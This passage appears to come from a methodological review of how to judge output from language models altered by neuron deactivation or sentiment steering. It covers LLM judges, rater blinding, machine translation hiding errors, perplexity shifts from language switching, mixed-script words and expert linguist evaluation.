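The judge's large lead over the experts in the first row is an artefact of features that never occurred in the texts. The judge received a perfect score for never reporting them, while kappa between the experts was undefined or zero. The paper uses the last row to conclude that the judge is about as reliable as the experts, which is true, but agreement is low for both. For an altered model, four questions about gibberish, looping, early truncation and repeated wording would probably be easier to answer consistently than 19 about subtle features of speech.

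### Choosing who reads the texts

| Reader | Cost | Likely bias | Detects well | Often misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors who know each text's origin | Little preparation | Expectation of a particular result | Severe damage, unexpected failures | Whether a slight difference is real |
| Authors who do not know it | Time to shuffle and score texts | Knowledge of the hypothesis, guesses about origin | Differences on a fixed scale | Failures outside the scale |
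| Outside raters | About 11.5 hours for the 296 texts | Different standards, leniency | Whether readers accept the text | Small differences between good texts |
| Experts | Scarce, specialised time | Different boundaries between categories | Fine distinctions between failures | Little within their field, but they can disagree |
| LLM judge | About 10 output tokens per score | Its own reading of the instructions | Large differences across many texts | Kinds of failure that its instructions describe poorly |

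Blinding matters most when the damage is mild, such as a slight loss of variety, because expectations can then most easily sway a reader. It works only if the altered model's answers are mixed in random order with answers from the intact model and a matched control, with no labels or file names that reveal their origin.

Preventing raters from seeing two answers to the same prompt further protects the blinding, but it makes paired comparisons less precise. In the study by Xenos and colleagues, 202 of the 296 texts had only one rater each. When one method's answer scored higher than another's, the difference could partly reflect a more lenient rater. Random assignment balances this out over many prompts but does not remove the noise.

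An LLM judge can score far more texts than people can, but small changes to its instructions affect both its accuracy and the number of tokens it generates. Macocco and colleagues found that the judge agreed better with people when it gave its score before explaining it, although the instructions they had adapted asked for the explanation first. Stopping after the score also cut each judgement from about 150 tokens to 10. Other judges may do better with the explanation first, so each study has to test the order.

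Missing scores also matter because they may be more common for damaged texts. The aphasia study excluded 18 of 294 answers because they had fewer than 20 characters (eight were empty), and another four because the judge returned nothing. The agreement figures therefore leave out the shortest answers, which are the most likely to have ended early. An experimenter who wants to count early endings has to record these answers before excluding them.

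Expert labels can also correct the failure rate that a judge reports. If the judge flags a share q of all texts, catches a share s of the true failures and wrongly flags a share w of the sound texts, the true failure rate is approximately

p = (q − w) / (s − w)

Suppose a judge flags 12 per cent of answers as loops, and a check against human labels shows that it catches 80 per cent of loops and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other texts. The estimated rate of looping is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 9 per cent. This correction is unreliable when the judge can barely recognise the fault. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caught 2 of 52 scrambled answers (3.8 per cent) and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 129 (1.6 per cent). Because these rates are so close, a change of one percentage point in the share of flagged texts would move the estimate by about 44 points.

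## Judging languages the evaluators do not speak

Tezuka and Inoue say in a footnote that they used machine translation for the Dutch, Korean and Italian answers because they are not proficient in those languages. Their wording suggests that this limited what they could judge. Most of what they report about the Dutch and Italian answers concerns length, line breaks, repetition and the number of different sentences, which anyone can judge without knowing the language. Japanese is the only individual language whose text they call "less fluent". Perhaps the Japanese answers were worse, or perhaps Tezuka and Inoue could only notice clumsy sentences in a language they knew. They may also have missed clumsy sentences in Aya expanse-8B's Korean, which they judged "close to normal".

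### What is visible without knowing the language

| Sign of damage | Can a non-speaker see it in the original text? |
|---|---|
| Exact loop | Yes, because the same letters recur |
| Unusual length or line breaks | Yes |
| Change of script, such as Korean to Latin letters | Yes, unless the scripts look alike |
| Change to a language in the same script | Only if the reader recognises one of the languages |
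| Repeated wording with small changes | Partly |
| Invented words | Rarely |
| Wrong endings or word order | Rarely |
| Unnatural phrasing | Almost never |

This ranking comes from reasoning rather than an experiment. It suggests that evaluators who don't speak a language will detect loops in it much more reliably than mild gibberish. If they report loops but no gibberish, that may be partly because they couldn't recognize mild gibberish.

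Counting can partly make up for evaluators not knowing a language, but the usual measures need adapting. Japanese has no spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces may count a whole sentence as one word and give the text a nearly perfect score for variety. Korean attaches particles to nouns, so one noun can appear in several forms and count as several words.

Length is also hard to compare across languages. Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, translated 1,000 short English prompts into ten other languages. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average prompt took 8.5 tokens in English, 14.4 in Javanese and 17.4 in Icelandic. Their length cap of 128 tokens fits about fifteen sentences as short as these prompts in English but only seven in Icelandic. With the same cap in every language, more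 answers will be cut off in Icelandic than in English, even if the intervention has no effect.

### How a translation can mislead

Tezuka and Inoue did not test what machine translation hid or added, so most of the case against it is inferred from how translation systems work.

A translation can repair the text. Suppose an altered model writes this in Dutch:

> De vissers trekt de boten op de strand.

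The verb is singular although the subject is plural, and "strand" has the wrong article. The correct sentence is "De vissers trekken de boten op het strand." A modern translation system writes English one token at a time and was trained on mostly fluent English. After "The fishermen", it will give "pull" a far higher probability than "pulls", whatever the ending of the Dutch verb. It will probably produce "The fishermen pull the boats onto the beach", which shows neither error.

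Even a faithful translation would hide the wrong article, because English has only one word for "the". It can also hide a questionable form of address. In one of Tezuka and Inoue's printed examples, the intact Mistral-7B writes as a company apologising to a customer and uses "hai avuto", the familiar Italian form of "you had". An Italian reader might expect the formal "ha avuto". The English version has "you experienced", which fits both.

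Translation can also make text look more or less varied than it is. If a model uses the same Dutch verb in every sentence, the translator may render it as "tie", "fasten" and "secure", which hides the repetition. The translator may also render both "huis" and "woning" as "house", removing variety that was in the original.

The translator is usually a neural text generator itself, so it can misrepresent loops and gibberish. It may shorten a repeated passage or start looping itself. It still predicts a next token when the input is meaningless, so it can produce a fluent English sentence that corresponds to nothing in the original. The reader would then record the answer as off topic instead of gibberish.

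Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, measured one way translation can add errors. They asked language models to translate the same sentences into English, first from their usual script and then from Latin letters, and scored each translation by its similarity to a reference translation. With the switch to Latin letters, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 0.72 to 0.42 for Hindi and from 0.75 to 0.67 for Russian. A reader who relied on such a translation might mistake an altered model's good Hindi in Latin letters for gibberish. These were general-purpose models, and a dedicated translation system might do better.

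A paired comparison removes only some of these problems. If the translator always mishandles a certain Korean construction, the error appears both before and after the intervention and cancels out. But if the translator repairs damaged text, the translation reads as fluently as one of sound text, so the comparison does not reveal the damage.

An experimenter can measure how often translation hides faults. A native speaker plants known faults, such as wrong endings, invented words or a repeated clause, in some of a set of sound answers. Someone else then reads translations of all the answers and looks for the faults. If this reader finds only a quarter of the faulty texts, seeing no failures in fifty translated answers rules out only failure rates above about 23 per cent.

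### When perplexity improves because the language has changed

Automatic scores can mislead a non-speaker even more than a translation can. Verma and colleagues looked for neurons that respond mainly to particular languages, and compared Hindi in Devanagari, its usual script, with Hindi in Latin letters. Some neurons counted as Hindi neurons only when the text was in Devanagari. While the model processed Hindi, the researchers replaced these neurons' activations with their average values for English.

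In Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity fell to 0.31 of its original value, while the same replacement in randomly chosen neurons left it at 0.97. Many of the model's texts had switched from Hindi to fluent English, but because low perplexity usually counts as good, the drop made the model seem much better at Hindi.

A model that switches from Hindi to English can lower its perplexity without improving in either language. Suppose it typically gives its own tokens a probability of 0.1 in Hindi and 0.3 in English, because it saw far more English in training. Its perplexity is then 10 in Hindi and 3.3 in English, so a complete switch to English reduces perplexity by two thirds.

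The same intervention had the opposite effect in Llama-3-8B, raising perplexity to 7.74 times its original value. Verma and colleagues attribute the rise to switches into other languages, such as Bengali. A change of language can therefore raise or lower perplexity, depending on how well the model predicts text in the new language.

The printed texts are better evidence of the switch than the exact ratios, which deserve some caution. The researchers used 100 sentences per language from FLORES+, a translation test set, but it is unclear whether they calculated perplexity on these sentences or on the model's continuations. Their explanation works only for continuations, because a model that has shifted towards English should assign a lower, not higher, probability to a given Hindi sentence. The published figures also imply that the intact Llama-3.2-1B had a perplexity of about 2,350 in English,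 compared with 12.38 for the much older GPT-2 Large on human text.

### Two scripts in one word

Verma and colleagues set a different group of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B to zero. These neurons responded to a particular language even after the researchers had shuffled the words in each sentence. Without them, the model sometimes mixed scripts within a single Hindi word.

One example is "किरायedarों", from the Hindi word for "tenants". The Latin letters "edar" replace the Devanagari in the middle of the word but spell roughly the same sounds, so the word is still recognisable when read aloud. Gemma-2-2B produced similar mixtures, such as "पनाma पेpers" for "Panama Papers" and, in Chinese, "斯坦ford" for "Stanford".

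Machine translation could easily turn all three back into normal English words, but anyone who glances at the original can see that something is wrong, even without knowing Hindi or Chinese. Evaluators who use machine translation should therefore keep the original text beside the translation.

Some mixtures are harder to spot. In one continuation, the Hindi word for "years old" begins with Bengali letters and ends with Devanagari ones. The two scripts are related, and a reader who knows neither may take them for one. A program can detect mixed scripts reliably because every character has a code that identifies its script. It should also count mixed words in the intact model's answers, since some mixed words are normal. Korean writers attach particles to Latin abbreviations, as in "AI는", and the Japanese word for T-shirt is "Tシャツ".

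When the researchers deactivated random neurons, or neurons that responded to a language only when its words were in their normal order, any change of script they saw came between words rather than within them. This suggests that mixing scripts within words is specific to the chosen neurons, but the researchers print selected examples and give no counts. The unaltered Llama-3.2-1B can also change script. It continued a Hindi sentence about police and protesters with English hashtags such as "#DelhiPolice".

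### Collapse under sentiment steering

Laurent and colleagues steered three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters toward positive or negative sentiment in eleven languages. They got the steering direction from lists of positive and negative words, either in English alone or in all eleven languages. When they steered too strongly, or steered every neuron in a layer instead of a selected few, the text became incoherent, which they call "linguistic collapse".

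| Model and prompt language | Output | What a non-speaker might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, German | Only line breaks | Nothing |
| Qwen3-4B, Indonesian | "ordered of,bbbdon of ordered of of of" | Little, since the fragments are plainly broken |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Javanese | "Itu makan. Bukan. I. But I. Not. I." | The first words are Indonesian |
| Gemma-3-4B, Javanese | "Nalokir sing bisaukak" | Which of these are real words |

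The last two examples show the limits of reading by eye. Most people would notice that the Llama text soon starts repeating "Not" and "I", but not that it was no longer Javanese even before the English began. In the Gemma text, "sing" is a common Javanese word, while the words around it look invented. A reader who knows no Javanese cannot tell them apart, although anyone can see that the text later breaks into single letters and hyphens.

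Laurent and colleagues chose these examples for illustration. All of them come from steering with the English direction, which was larger than the multilingual one and caused collapse more often. The paper's chart of steering strengths marks collapsed settings in black, without a sentiment score, but gives no numerical criterion for collapse.

Laurent and colleagues suggest that output in languages with little training data collapses sooner because the model's internal representations of those languages are more compact. In Gemma, the multilingual direction had a length of about 5,000, and the corresponding direction for Javanese about 2,000. A steering strength that is moderate for English could therefore be excessive for Javanese. If this is right, evaluators who check a steering strength only in a language they speak may approve one that ruins output in languages they cannot read.

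### What automatic language identification adds

A language identifier, a program that estimates which language a text is in, can detect a switch between two languages that look alike to the evaluator. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, split each answer at its line breaks and ran fastText, a widely used identifier, on every line. They marked a line as unknown if fastText's confidence was below 0.5, and calculated the share of lines in the expected language.

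Labelling the language of each line can reveal an answer that starts in Italian and ends in English, which a single label for the whole text would hide. But every line counts equally, so an answer with four short Italian headings and one long English paragraph is counted as 80 per cent Italian, although most of its words are English. Weighting each line by its number of characters would avoid this. A switch within a line can still go undetected, because each line gets only one label.

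Language identification also reveals little about quality. It relies mainly on which letters and words occur, so an endless Dutch loop or a list of Dutch words in random order should still count as Dutch. *Language Arithmetics* asked six simple questions in 21 languages, switching off the neurons for the language of the question and strengthening those for another. Llama-3.1-8B answered in the intended language in up to 55.4 per cent of cases, according to fastText, but the paper acknowledges that the fluency of such answers still needs rigorous evaluation.

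The same study shows that evaluators can face this problem even if all their prompts are in English. With the English neurons switched off, Llama-3.1-8B answered some English questions in Spanish, French or Russian. As the researchers switched off the neurons of more languages, the model answered in others, including Thai and Vietnamese.

Automatic language identification is least certain for the languages where non-speakers need it most. Laurent and colleagues used GlotLID, an identifier designed for languages with little data, to measure the share of steered texts that were in the language of the prompt. For Gemma steered with the multilingual direction, the share was 99.7 per cent for English, 90.1 for Hausa, 64.5 for Javanese and 46.1 for Sundanese. Javanese and Sundanese are related to each other and to Indonesian, and all three are normally written in Latin letters, so some of the apparent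 switches may be identification errors. The paper does not report the same rates for unsteered text, which would show how often the model switched languages without steering.

### Whether a language-model judge can read for them

Evaluators who don't know a language can use an LLM judge in place of a reader who does, but the judge's accuracy in English may not carry over. Laurent and colleagues tested this for GPT-4.1, which had labelled their texts as positive, negative or neutral. They drew 150 English and 150 Javanese texts, 50 per label in each language. One author checked the English texts and a native speaker checked the Javanese ones, both without seeing the judge's labels.

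| Label given by GPT-4.1 | Correct in English | Correct in Javanese |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 94% | 92% |
| Positive | 100% | 72% |
| Neutral | 96% | 70% |
| Average | 96.7% | 78.0% |

The drop from English to Javanese is too large to be chance. The Wilson interval runs from about 92 to 99 per cent for English and from 71 to 84 per cent for Javanese. Part of the drop could still come from differences between the checkers, since a different person checked each language and nobody reviewed their judgements.

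In most of its 33 errors in Javanese, the judge confused neutral texts with positive or negative ones. But of the 50 texts it called positive, the native speaker called seven negative, while the judge made no such reversal in English. The sample also contained equal numbers of each label, so the average accuracy should not be expected on ordinary output. If most of a model's texts are neutral, the accuracy would be closer to the 70 per cent for that label.

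These figures concern sentiment, and a judge could be better or worse at recognising broken text. The instructions allowed only the answers "Positive", "Negative" and "Neutral", so the judge had to put word salad into one of these classes. Incoherent text could therefore be counted as text with the wrong sentiment. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse fluency in depth and that high sentiment scores do not guarantee coherent text.

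Upadhyaya and Sikdar had three language models score the fluency of each answer from 0, for completely broken text, to 3, for text that reads naturally. They used the majority label and checked 50 answers per language, but they report no agreement figure for fluency. Even if all 50 labels in a language were right, up to 5.8 per cent of the rest could be wrong.

Their instructions to the judges did not mention the expected language, so a fluent English answer to a Hindi question could receive full marks. This is reasonable if a separate check covers the language, as it did in their study. Someone who used the fluency score alone would miss every fluent answer in the wrong language.

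Taking a majority of three judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge mislabels 20 per cent of texts. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 · 0.2² · 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104,

or about 10 per cent. If they all fail on the same texts, it remains wrong 20 per cent of the time. Shared errors are a particular risk in languages with little training data, because all three models may have learned from much the same small body of text. Agreement between the judges therefore cannot replace a check by someone who knows the language.

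### What expert readers contribute

Gamallo, Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Open Generative Large Language Models for Galician*, had six expert linguists look for specific errors in text written in Galician, a Romance language spoken mainly in north-western Spain. The researchers cut each of 60 human-written passages into a beginning and a continuation. Two models, neither deliberately damaged, then wrote their own continuations for the same beginnings, limited to the length of the original.

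The linguists saw a beginning with one continuation, written by either a person or a model, and never saw the same beginning twice in one test. They answered yes or no for each of six kinds of error:

- errors of form, such as spelling or punctuation;
- content that makes no sense in context;
- an unsuitable style or register;
- unjustified repetition;
- offensive content;
- factual mistakes.

Almost all the errors were in the first two categories.

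| Texts with at least one error | Form | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 27% | 9% |
| Carballo-bloom-1.3B | 41% | 28% |
| Carballo-cerebras-1.3B | 22% | 28% |

The human texts are the most useful part of this design. The second model made errors of form in 22 per cent of its texts, but the human texts had slightly more, mostly in punctuation. Without that comparison, a reader would probably blame the model. Gamallo and colleagues concluded that the models had learned these habits from insufficiently cleaned training texts. They also urge caution because the samples were small. A difference of five percentage points could easily be chance.

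Translation into English would probably hide a larger share of the errors of form than of the errors of content. Most of the content errors were abrupt changes of topic, which a translation would usually preserve. Many errors of form would disappear, either because the translator corrected them or because English has no equivalent. Galician, for instance, can open a question with an inverted question mark, and an English translation would not show that the mark was missing.

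The categories would need some changes for altered models. "Unjustified repetition" covers both looping and lost variety, and no question covers output in the wrong language. The linguists, like the raters in the study by Xenos and colleagues, were told to ignore incomplete endings, so early truncation would need its own question. The workload is manageable, since the task took each linguist about an hour on average.

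If no suitable reader is available, an experimenter can sometimes test the same components in a language the team knows. Tezuka and Inoue chose a set of Type-1 neurons for each language, but the sets overlap heavily. Deactivating the Italian set changed LLaMA3-8B's average hidden state for Japanese text about as much as deactivating the Japanese set did. The cosine similarity to the original state was 0.05 with the Italian neurons off and −0.02 with the Japanese neurons off. They could have deactivated the Italian neurons and read the model's Japanese answers directly. This would have shown whether those neurons matter for writing in general, but not how deactivating them affected the model's Italian.

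The approach is much less suitable for Type-2 neurons, which are more specific to one language. The similarity for Japanese was 0.74 after deactivating the Italian set, compared with 0.39 after deactivating the Japanese set. Someone who reads Italian has to examine the output to learn how the Italian set affects that language.
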